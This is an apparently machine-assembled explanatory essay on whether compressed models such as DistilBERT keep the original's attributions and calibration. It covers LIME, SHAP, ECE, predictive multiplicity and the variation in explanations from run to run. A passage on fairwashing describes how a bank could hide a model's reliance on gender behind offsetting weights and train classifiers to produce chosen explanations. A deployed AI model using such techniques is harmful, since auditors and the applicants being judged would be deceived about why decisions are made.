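# Does equal accuracy mean a compressed model explains itself and can be relied on like the original?

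## What is compared when a compressed model replaces the original

Model compression makes a trained machine-learning model smaller, so that it needs less memory, runs faster and costs less to operate. Engineers usually accept the smaller model as a replacement if it gets about as many test questions right as the original. They then tend to assume that it also reaches its answers for the same reasons, and that its stated confidence can be trusted as much.

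A team might use BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, to spot duplicate questions on a forum. This task, called paraphrase identification, involves deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. DistilBERT is a smaller relative of BERT-base. *Compressed Models are NOT Trust-equivalent to Their Large Counterparts* (Rai, Shelke, Kothari and Awekar, 2025) reports that, after training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERT-base reached an accuracy of 90.85% and DistilBERT 89.9%. DistilBERT has 66 million weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against 110 million, occupies 268 megabytes against 440, and took about 155 seconds against 260. The test set held roughly 40,000 pairs, so switching to DistilBERT would mean a net loss of fewer than 400 correct answers, which most teams would accept for a smaller, faster model.

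Accuracy here is the share of test items that a model gets right. Two models have performance parity when their overall scores on a benchmark, a shared test set, are equal or nearly equal. There is no fixed threshold for "nearly equal", and models with parity on one benchmark may not have it on another. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT-base's performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. DistilBERT scored 88.5 on GLUE's Quora task and BERT-base scored 89.6. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT-base scored 69.3.

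### How models get smaller

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. A weight usually takes 32 or 16 bits; an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. In the simplest scheme, software finds the range that a block of weights covers, divides it into evenly spaced levels and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.4371 becomes about 0.435 at 8 bits and about 0.467 at 4 bits. Storing BERT-base at 8 bits per weight instead of 32 would shrink it from 440 megabytes to about 110. The architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) stays the same, and every weight is kept in approximate form. Each rounding error is small, but the errors pass through every later layer, where they may cancel or add up.

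Pruning deletes parts of a trained model. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, distinguish pruning methods by what they delete. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from anywhere in the model. It preserves accuracy well, but the gaps are irregular, so ordinary processors often run the pruned model no faster. Structured pruning removes neurons, attention heads (components that relate the words of a text to one another) or entire layers. This makes the model faster but usually lowers accuracy more. Tropeano and colleagues remove attention layers one by one. They feed the model a small sample of text, compare each layer's input with its output, and delete the layer that changes its input least. The remaining weights keep their exact values unless someone retrains the model afterwards, but they now receive different inputs from the layers before them.

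Distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, which holds more information than the right answer alone. Sanh and colleagues give the example of a sentence about "the beginning of a beautiful" something: BERT-base puts most of its probability on "day" and "life", followed by a long tail of reasonable options such as "future" and "story". To bring out that tail in training, they soften the outputs of both models with a temperature T:

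p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is a model's raw score for option i. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 turn into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. Nothing in this step ties the student's inner workings to the teacher's, so distillation may keep only the output behaviour. DistilBERT happens to keep more. Its makers gave it half of BERT-base's layers, started it from every second layer of the teacher, and added a training term that pulls the internal vectors of the two models into line. When they started from random weights instead, the GLUE average fell by 3.69 points.

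Based only on how the models are made, we would expect a quantized model to stay closest to the original's reasons and a distilled one to have the most room to differ, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

### Attributions and how to check them

Researchers mostly use attributions to compare reasons. An attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a region of pixels, by how much it contributed to a prediction.

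*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that only needs to query the model. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts those outputs from the words present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original text. The formula is limited to a handful of words, and each word's coefficient is its attribution.

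*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output when no words are known and adds the words one at a time. A word's SHAP value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Suppose a sentiment model gives a 0.5 probability of "positive" with no words known, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "not" changes the output by −0.1 when it is added first and by −0.8 when it is added after "good", so its SHAP value is −0.45. The same calculation gives +0.05 for "good", and the two values add up to −0.4, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. An input of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice a variant called Kernel SHAP samples some of them and estimates the values by weighted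 regression.

For images, a common choice is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each of many "feature maps" records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM computes how much a small change in each map would raise the score of the predicted class, adds up the maps weighted by these sensitivities, and discards negative values. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for some standard networks. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed such visualizations to untrained people, who could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both had made identical predictions, so the visualizations evidently carried information beyond the predictions themselves.

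Two models' attributions for the same input can be compared by counting the top-ranked features they share, but the score depends on what that count is divided by. Tropeano and colleagues divide by the length of the list, so two lists of ten that share eight features score 0.8. Rai and Shelke divide by the number of distinct features across both lists, so the same lists score 8/12, or 0.67.

Overlap shows only whether two explanations agree, and either may misdescribe its own model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) separates plausible explanations, which match what people find relevant, from faithful ones, which reflect what the prediction depended on. It tests faithfulness by removing words from the input and measuring the drop in the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the words the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop after removing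 all the others. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.41 without the three top-ranked words and to 0.88 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is then 0.51 and sufficiency 0.04. Both are good results, because a faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. *ERASER* averages each score over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

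A plausible explanation can be far from faithful. On a set of commonsense questions in the same study, a model's attention weights, its internal measure of which words to combine, matched human markings better than LIME did (0.606 against 0.544 on a scale up to 1). But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.223, compared with 0.080 for the top words by attention and 0.072 for words ranked at random.

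For images, the counterparts are deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in *RISE* (2018). For deletion, they grey out pixels from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class. A faithful attribution makes the curve drop early, so a small area under it is good. For insertion, they start from a blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. The choice of filling can affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of picture on a plain canvas a "balloon". *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because its test pictures stay close to the real one, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it and favours attributions that spread widely. Attribution methods can rank differently on the two curves.

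DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and comparing two models is harder still. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both differences in confidence. Tropeano and colleagues point out that a model that has become less confident overall will tend to score lower on both, so a fall in comprehensiveness after compression does not by itself prove that the explanations got worse.

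### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration as the match between that number and the actual rate of success: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

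ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. Here are 100 predictions on a two-way question:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

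The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.08, so the model is overconfident by eight percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest single gap, which is 0.11 here.

ECE has two known weaknesses. First, it depends on where the bins are drawn, which *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* gives as a reason for adding a measure without bins to its own tests. Second, it doesn't measure whether confidence separates good answers from bad ones. The model in the table got 73 of 100 right. If it had reported a confidence of 0.73 every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* calls the ability to separate good answers from bad ones refinement. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability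 a model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Researchers often report it next to ECE because it reflects both calibration and refinement.

### The same, or as good

These measures compare either how similar the two models are or how good they are. Attribution overlap measures whether the compressed model relies on the same features as the original. Comprehensiveness and deletion curves measure whether the compressed model's explanations are as faithful to it as the original's explanations were to the original. Confidence can be compared for similarity, by checking whether the two models have similar error rates at each level of confidence, or for quality, by checking whether the compressed model is at least as well calibrated.

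A compressed model can do as well as the original on measures of quality and still behave differently. Suppose a compressed version of the model in the table also gets 73 answers right. It gives 50 predictions an average confidence of 0.55, of which 31 are correct, and the other 50 an average of 0.75, of which 42 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.07 and 0.09, so the ECE is again 0.08. But the original was overconfident and its replacement is underconfident, and a clinic that acts only on predictions above 0.8 would go from 50 usable predictions to none. Similarly, LIME's explanations may describe two models equally well even though the models depend on entirely different words.

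An explanation can also be faithful to a model that relies on bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME was useful because it accurately showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

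### Does a matching score settle the matter?

Much compression research proceeds as if equal accuracy were enough. Tropeano and colleagues observe that most pruning studies evaluate their models by accuracy and running time. This is more a habit than a stated position, but it can be defended. Suppose a model detects duplicate questions, nobody reads its explanations, no later step uses its confidence, and the team never examined the original's reasons before deploying it. It would then be odd to ask more of the compressed model than equally good answers. This defence assumes that the benchmark resembles the data the model will receive in use, and the newsgroup classifier shows that this assumption may not hold.

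Rai and Shelke argue that equal accuracy is not enough. They count two models as "trust-equivalent" only if both rely on the same input features and have similar calibration, and they report that compressed variants of BERT-base fall short on both. They give two hypothetical cases in which people depend on something accuracy does not measure: a doctor who accepts only high-confidence diagnoses, and a lender whose compressed model is as accurate as the old one but has begun to weigh applicants' names.

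Even so, a replacement may not need to resemble the original if it is sound on its own terms. The original may be a poor standard. A compressed copy of the newsgroup classifier that stopped relying on "Posting" would fail a comparison with the original but be the better model. Rai and Shelke allow for this. Their framework does not rate either model as better, and they concede that one might prefer the smaller model's basis for its prediction in an example where it used words from both questions and BERT-base used words from only one. Poor calibration can also often be repaired. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, corrects much of it, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy.

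How closely a compressed model needs to match the original seems to depend mainly on what people have built around the original. A hospital that tuned its alarm threshold to the original's confidence, or an auditor who approved the original's grounds for refusing loans, has to redo that work if the compressed model differs, even for the better. A team that has built nothing around the original can judge the compressed model as it would any other.

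## What equal accuracy guarantees and what it leaves open

Two models with the same accuracy on a test set make the same number of mistakes on it, but they may make different mistakes, report different confidence or rely on different features. Simple arithmetic shows how far they can differ.

### Which items each model gets right

Suppose the original and the compressed model each get 900 of 1,000 items right and 100 wrong. Let b be the number of items that both get wrong. The original is then alone in its mistake on 100 − b items, and so is the compressed model. The number of items that one gets right and the other gets wrong is

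(100 − b) + (100 − b) = 200 − 2b

Since b can be anything from 0 to 100, this number can range from 0 to 200. At 200, the two models share no mistakes, and one item in five has changed from right to wrong or wrong to right without changing the score. If the mistakes were statistically independent, the models would share about 10 of them and differ on about 180 items. Real models usually share more mistakes, because some items are hard for both.

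If two models make unequal numbers of errors, the number of items they answer differently lies between the difference and the sum of their error counts, provided the sum is no larger than the test set. BERT-base and DistilBERT made about 3,660 and 4,040 errors on the roughly 40,000 Quora pairs, so they could disagree on as few as 380 pairs or as many as 7,700. When questions have more than two options, the models can also disagree on items they both get wrong, by choosing different wrong answers.

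*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves the general upper limit. If the best model has error rate R and another model's error rate is at most ε higher, their predictions differ on at most 2R + ε of the data. The limit therefore falls as accuracy rises. Two models that are both 99% accurate can disagree on at most 20 items, rather than the 200 above.

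An example from the same paper reaches this limit. In it, 100 points fall into four groups of 25, and four simple classifiers each get a different group wrong and the other three right. All four have 75% accuracy, the best possible for a classifier of that type on this data. Any two disagree on 50% of the points, twice their error rate, and all four never agree on any point. Marx and colleagues call it predictive multiplicity when a prediction problem has several equally good models whose predictions conflict.

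They also measured it on real data. One dataset, derived from the ProPublica news organisation's study of the COMPAS risk tool, records whether defendants were arrested again. The best linear model had an error rate of 32.7%, so a model with an error rate one percentage point higher could in theory give a different prediction for 66.4% of people. The largest difference they found was 17%. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that one point was picked.

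These figures come from a deliberate search for disagreement, which is not how anyone compresses a model. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models by an ordinary method with varying settings, the figures fell to 7% and 10%. So the bound is the most disagreement that equal scores permit, and a compressed model may disagree far less. How often compression changes answers has to be measured, which a later section covers.

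The bound still helps interpret such measurements. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a measure that places the observed disagreement on a scale from the least to the most that the two error rates allow. Fifty changed answers in 1,000 are 25% of the possible range for two models at 90% accuracy, which can differ on at most 200 answers, but 83% for two models at 97%, which can differ on at most 60.

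### The same answers with different confidence

Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest raw score. Doubling every raw score leaves the highest one highest, so no answer changes, but confidence does. Take a model for yes-or-no questions that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0. With two options, confidence depends on the gap between their raw scores:

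confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A confidence of 90% corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.197. Doubling the scores doubles the gap to 4.394, which raises confidence to 81/82, or 98.8%. The model is still right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.088. Someone reading its output would think the odds of a correct answer were 81 to 1, when they are still 9 to 1. Halving the original scores makes the model underconfident, with a confidence of 75% and an ECE of 0.15.

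Temperature scaling can undo the doubling, but no single constant can undo a change that randomly raises confidence on some items and lowers it on others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example with 200 positive and 200 negative cases, on which two classifiers make identical yes-or-no predictions. One classifier estimates the risk of a particular case at 9.3%, and the other estimates it at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by estimated risk would charge that borrower a different rate depending on which classifier it chose.

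### The same outputs for different reasons

Two models can also give identical outputs on a test set, including their confidence, and still use different features. Suppose features x₁ and x₂ have the same value on every test input, and model A outputs x₁ while model B outputs x₂. Their test outputs are identical, so no score computed from those outputs, including accuracy and calibration, can distinguish them. SHAP can give them different explanations for the input (1, 1). If missing features are replaced with 0, adding x₁ raises model A's output from 0 to 1 and adding x₂ doesn't change it, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. For model B, the attributions are reversed.

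In practice, exact duplicates are rare but near-duplicates are common. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considered the search for the best five-variable formula from 30 candidate variables. Of the roughly 140,000 possible sets of five, usually many come within 1% of the lowest error. He gave three such formulas as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

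Breiman warned statisticians against drawing conclusions about the world from a single well-fitting model. His point also applies, less directly, to compression. If models that use different variables can be equally accurate, a compressed model's good score is weak evidence that it uses the same variables as the original. A SHAP explanation that is accurate for the original may therefore not apply to the compressed model.

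The choice among such models starts to matter when features that occurred together in the training data no longer do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test performance. One example is a formula that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that researchers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of the formula, choosing different variants from the clusters. The versions performed about equally well on British test data, which resembled the training data. Performance varied far more on data from people the study classed as non-British, and a version's rank on the British data was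 a poor guide to its rank on the non-British data (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone can exploit this freedom on purpose. In its hypothetical example, a bank's model gives an applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An explanation that multiplies each feature by its weight now shows huge contributions from income and taxes, which almost cancel, and gender's contribution looks negligible beside them, even though the bank discriminates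 exactly as much as before.

They also prove a general version for explanations based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Realistic images are a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and only a few directions of change from a given image keep it realistic. The model's outputs on realistic images determine its gradient in those directions but not in the others. If k of n directions are realistic, then for any model and almost any desired explanation, there is a second model that agrees with the first on all realistic inputs and whose explanations match the desired ones with a mean squared error of at most k/n (after rescaling).

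Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to imitate an original classifier's outputs while producing explanations shaped like the number 42. On three standard image datasets, the explanations closely resembled the target (about 0.8 on a similarity scale up to 1), and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

Compression doesn't train a model toward a chosen explanation, so this doesn't show that compressed models have misleading explanations. But half of that training procedure, matching the original's outputs on the training data, is much the same as distillation. The other half, changing the explanations, succeeded because matching the outputs didn't determine the explanations. Ordinary distillation doesn't control the explanations, so they may or may not be close to the teacher's.

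If a dozen equally accurate models disagree about a loan applicant, the original's decision was also partly a matter of luck, so a replacement that decides differently is not necessarily worse. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) treat the disagreement itself as the problem. They use held-out data to find places where some of the equally good models are biased, correct the predictions there, and suggest distilling the reconciled predictions into one model for use. This strengthens the case for judging a replacement by its own quality, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the replacement to behave like the original.

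### A compressed model is not an arbitrary rival

A compressed model is derived from the original, but the argument so far has treated it like any other model with the same score. Quantization slightly rounds the original's weights, and distillation trains the smaller model to match the original's outputs. Engineers who expect the compressed model to behave like the original are relying on how it was made as well as on the matching score. Where the two models' outputs really are close, that settles much of what equal accuracy leaves open.

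Suppose compression changes every raw score by at most d. The winning option's score can fall by at most d and any other option's can rise by at most d, so the winner's lead shrinks by at most 2d. If the top two scores were more than 2d apart before compression, the answer stays the same.

With d = 0.1, answers can change only where the lead was 0.2 or less, which on a yes-or-no question means a confidence of 55% or less. If 30 of the 1,000 items are that close, at most 30 answers can change, whereas equal accuracy alone allowed 200. The condition also limits changes in confidence. If the original model's confidence in an answer is 90%, the compressed model's must be between 88.1% and 91.7%. Doubling the scores, as in the earlier example, would break the condition because it moved the gap by 2.2, and the limit is 0.2. The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. At d = 1, any answer with a confidence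 of up to 88% could change.

ECE is an exception, because it can change a lot even when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of exactly 0.75 and 75 of them are correct, so its ECE is 0. A compressed version reports 0.751 for the correct ones and 0.749 for the others. If the border between two bins lies at 0.75, one bin has 100% accuracy and the other 0%, and the ECE is 0.37. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses a similar example to prove that an arbitrarily small shift can take ECE from 0 to about one half. Real rounding errors are unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones so completely. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes an alternative, smooth calibration error, which avoids sharp borders and so changes little when the predictions change little.

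To estimate d, one can run both models on a sample of inputs and take the largest difference, but the outputs may differ more on other inputs. Some researchers prove a limit instead. *ReluDiff* (2020) takes a network and a compressed copy, for example one with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and tries to verify that their outputs differ by less than a chosen amount for every input in a given region. *NeuroDiff* (2020) has the same aim, and works forward through both networks to compute limits on each neuron's value and on the difference between its values in the two networks. In a small example with two inputs, *QEBVerif* (2022) finds that outputs differ by at most about 0.044 over a region when only the weights are rounded, and by at most about 0.067 when the values passing through the network are rounded too. These proofs cover only inputs in the chosen region.

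### From close outputs to close attributions

Close outputs also put a limit on SHAP values, since each of these is an average of changes in output. Write v(S) for the original's output when it has only the set of words S, and v′(S) for the compressed model's. To compute v(S), SHAP fills in the missing words in some way and runs the model, often averaging over several fillings. If the two models' outputs differ by at most d on every one of these filled-in inputs, then v(S) and v′(S) also differ by at most d. For word i, each term in the average is

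v(S with i) − v(S)

Each part can change by at most d, so the term can change by at most 2d. The SHAP value is an average of such terms, so it can also change by at most 2d.

In the "not good" example, a compressed model might output 0.52 instead of 0.5 with no words, 0.38 instead of 0.4 for "not", 0.92 instead of 0.9 for "good", and 0.08 instead of 0.1 for both words, so that d = 0.02. Adding "not" then changes the output by −0.14 when it comes first and by −0.84 when it comes after "good". The SHAP value of "not" goes from −0.45 to −0.49, a change of 0.04, which is the full 2d.

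A shift of 0.04 makes little difference to a value of −0.45, but the SHAP value of "good" was only +0.05, so at d = 0.03 it could turn negative. Subtracting one word's SHAP value from another's cancels most terms, leaving an average of differences v(S with i) − v(S with j). The gap between two words therefore also moves by at most 2d, and they can swap ranks only if their values were within 2d of each other.

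In a long text, many words will be that close. SHAP values add up to the total change in output, which for a probability is at most 1, so 25 words that all push in the same direction have an average value of at most 0.04. Even with d = 0.02, much of their order could change. A low overlap between two models' top-ranked words can therefore come from small shifts among words that never mattered much. Comparing the attribution values themselves would show whether that is the cause.

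Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a result of this type for methods that remove features and observe the output, including leaving out one feature at a time. They measure the distance between two full sets of attributions as the square root of the sum of squared differences. For n features, this distance is at most 2√n × d, so with 100 features and d = 0.01 the limit is 0.2. They conclude that attributions should stay similar after accurate distillation or quantization. They also note that their worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic.

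LIME belongs to the same family, but its constant depends on its settings, so the figure of 2d doesn't apply to it in general. In practice, both methods also use random samples, which add more variation.

### Why gradients are different

There is no corresponding limit for explanations that use gradients. Let the original be f(x) = x, and let the compressed model add a small, fast ripple:

g(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x)

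Suppose the original model is f(x) = x and the compressed model is g(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.001. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 1 + 10 × cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. A gradient explanation, which uses the slope to measure the input's importance, therefore gives the input eleven times its original importance at x = 0 and the opposite sign at x = 0.000314. Shrinking the sine term and raising its frequency brings the outputs closer together and can leave the slopes as far apart as before.

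Quantization can change a function's slope a lot while barely changing its value. A function that rounds x to the nearest hundredth is never off by more than 0.005, but its graph is a staircase, with a slope of 0 everywhere except at the jumps. Engineers who round the values inside a network as well as its weights have to replace the true slope with a substitute to compute a useful gradient. Grad-CAM heat maps depend on gradients, so if they change after compression, the network's outputs may still have changed very little. Comparing the original and compressed models by removing parts of the picture may give a different result.

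Close outputs don't guarantee similar inner workings either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that models whose predicted probabilities are close on average over the data can still have internal representations (the vectors they compute on the way to an answer) that are far apart, even after allowing for a simple change of coordinates. It also reports dissimilar representations in image classifiers that gave high probability to the same labels.

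### The inputs on which outputs must be close

Close outputs from the compressed and original models support conclusions about answers, confidence and SHAP values that equal scores do not. The inputs on which the outputs must be close depend on the conclusion. Close outputs on the benchmark are enough to show that few benchmark answers changed. Conclusions about SHAP values also require close outputs on inputs that no benchmark contains, such as sentences with words missing, because SHAP runs the models on those too.

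In the duplicate-feature example, models A and B agree on the whole test set, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. But SHAP removes one feature at a time, which means evaluating the models on the input (1, 0), for which A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. So d is 1 on the inputs SHAP uses, and the limit of 2d is useless. Checking only some of the inputs doesn't help much. If two models' probabilities are within 0.01 of each other on 70% of the filled-in inputs for some set of words, and nobody has checked the other 30%, then by the reasoning of Lin and colleagues the averaged outputs could differ by up to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.31.

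One way round this is to fill in only values that fit the features still present. If x₁ is 1, the filled-in x₂ must also be 1, so SHAP never leaves the realistic inputs. Two models that are close on realistic inputs then get close explanations. When the features average 0 over the data, models A and B get the same explanation, 0.5 for each feature. But each explanation gives half the credit to a feature its model never reads, which would make this method a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model reads applicants' names. Lin and colleagues add that realistic values are harder to compute and more prone to error.

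How likely a compressed model is to stay close to the original on unrealistic inputs probably depends on how it was made. Quantization rounds the weights the same way for every input, so there is no particular reason to expect a quantized model to diverge from the original on sentences with missing words, though it could. A distilled student learned to match its teacher on ordinary text. Unless its training data also included sentences with missing words, it could pass every benchmark and still produce quite different outputs from its teacher's on the inputs that LIME or SHAP uses.

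## How much explanations and calibration vary without any compression

A model's explanations can vary even without compression. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can give different top features. Retraining the model can also change them. A difference between an original and a compressed model counts as an effect of compression only if it is larger than this baseline variation. Calibration needs the same check because ECE is estimated from a limited number of test items and varies with which items are used.

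### How much two lists overlap by chance

Imagine drawing two random lists of K words from a text of n words. Each word on one list has a K/n chance of also being on the other, so the lists share K × K/n = K²/n words on average. Rai and Shelke's overlap measure, shared words divided by distinct words, is called the Jaccard score. If two lists of K share s words, they contain 2K − s distinct words, so the score is

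J = s / (2K − s)

For lists of ten, chance alone produces these values:

| Words in the text | Shared by chance | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3 | about 0.71 |
| 20 | 5 | about 0.33 |
| 40 | 2.5 | about 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | about 0.05 |

Two ten-word lists drawn from a 12-word question must share at least eight words, so their Jaccard score cannot fall below 0.67. In a 100-word text, the same score would be strong evidence of agreement.

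Solving the formula for s turns a reported score back into a number of shared words:

s = 2KJ / (1 + J)

For two lists of ten words, a score of 0.5 means they share about 6.7 words, not five. Many studies of text compare the top 25% of words instead of a fixed number. Two random selections would then score about 1/7, or 0.14, whatever the length of the text.

### Running the same explainer twice

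Researchers first noticed with LIME that explanations can vary between runs. *DLIME* (2019) reports that LIME gave different explanations for the same case from a breast cancer dataset, even with 5,000 random variations of the case per run. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on one such case, each using 1,000 variations and keeping the top five features. Only three features were selected consistently, and their order changed between runs. More variations per run make LIME steadier, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

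In a larger test of SHAP, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*) ran it five times on the same model and input, each time taking the filler values for missing features from a different "background" of 100 training rows. They compared all ten pairs of runs. For a neural network trained on German Credit, a small set of loan records, the top feature differed in 4.4% of the comparisons. On a larger set, Give Me Some Credit, it differed in 42.9%, and the five runs did not all agree on the top feature for about two thirds of the borrowers.

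The SHAP values moved very little. One German Credit applicant had a 0.94 predicted probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the SHAP value of the applicant's savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065, enough to move savings between first and fourth place. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs. But the case shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, and that sampling noise alone can reorder features with similar SHAP values.

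Repeated runs agree more often when the background is larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. Replacing the random rows with the centres of clusters in the data also makes repeated runs agree much better, but the explanations can still be far from those that use the whole training set. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features differed from those found with the whole training set in 89% of cases with cluster centres and 6% with random rows.

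Changing the explainer's settings has a similar effect. LIME needs a reference input to represent missing features, and *GLIME* (2023) found that different references gave different top features even with more than 2,000 samples. The average Jaccard score for the single top feature stayed below 0.7. An experiment that used one reference for the original model and another for the compressed model would therefore find differences unrelated to compression.

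### Training the same model twice

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared pairs of models that were identical except for a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They trained four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each) on four tasks: classifying financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and biographies. The two models in a pair started with the same pretrained weights but different random weights in the added layers. The researchers compared explanations only for texts on which both models gave the same answer.

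They also compared each trained model with one whose top layers still had random weights. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and task were:

| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients (gradients summed along a path to the input) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
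| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

These are Jaccard scores for the top 25% of words, so chance would give about 0.14. By the conversion formula, SHAP's 0.65 means that the two lists shared about 79% of their words, so roughly one top word in five changed without any compression. Individual combinations scored between 0.50 and 0.75. Two copies of DistilBERT agreed slightly more with each other than two copies of BERT did (0.70 against 0.65 on average), so the distilled model's explanations were no less repeatable in this test.

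The comparison with untrained models makes the gradient scores hard to interpret. With plain gradients, a trained model's explanations matched an untrained model's as closely as they matched another trained model's. A score of 0.68 between an original and a compressed model would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned to use the same words. SHAP distinguished the two cases much better on average, although for RoBERTa on whole film reviews, the trained model's explanations matched the untrained model's (0.85) more closely than its retrained copy's (0.50).

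Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in text is one cause of the variation. A film review often contains several words of praise, and a model can reach the right answer from any of them. But their SHAP scores include sampling noise from SHAP itself, and the study used only two seeds per combination, so the results do not show how much of the variation came from training.

How much explanations vary also depends on the explainer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared explanations across ten BERT models pretrained from different random weights. Explanations were more similar with a method that tracks how information from different words mixes inside the model than with gradient methods. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found Jaccard scores of only 0.33 to 0.44 between attention-based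 explanations from four ordinary models trained from different starting weights.

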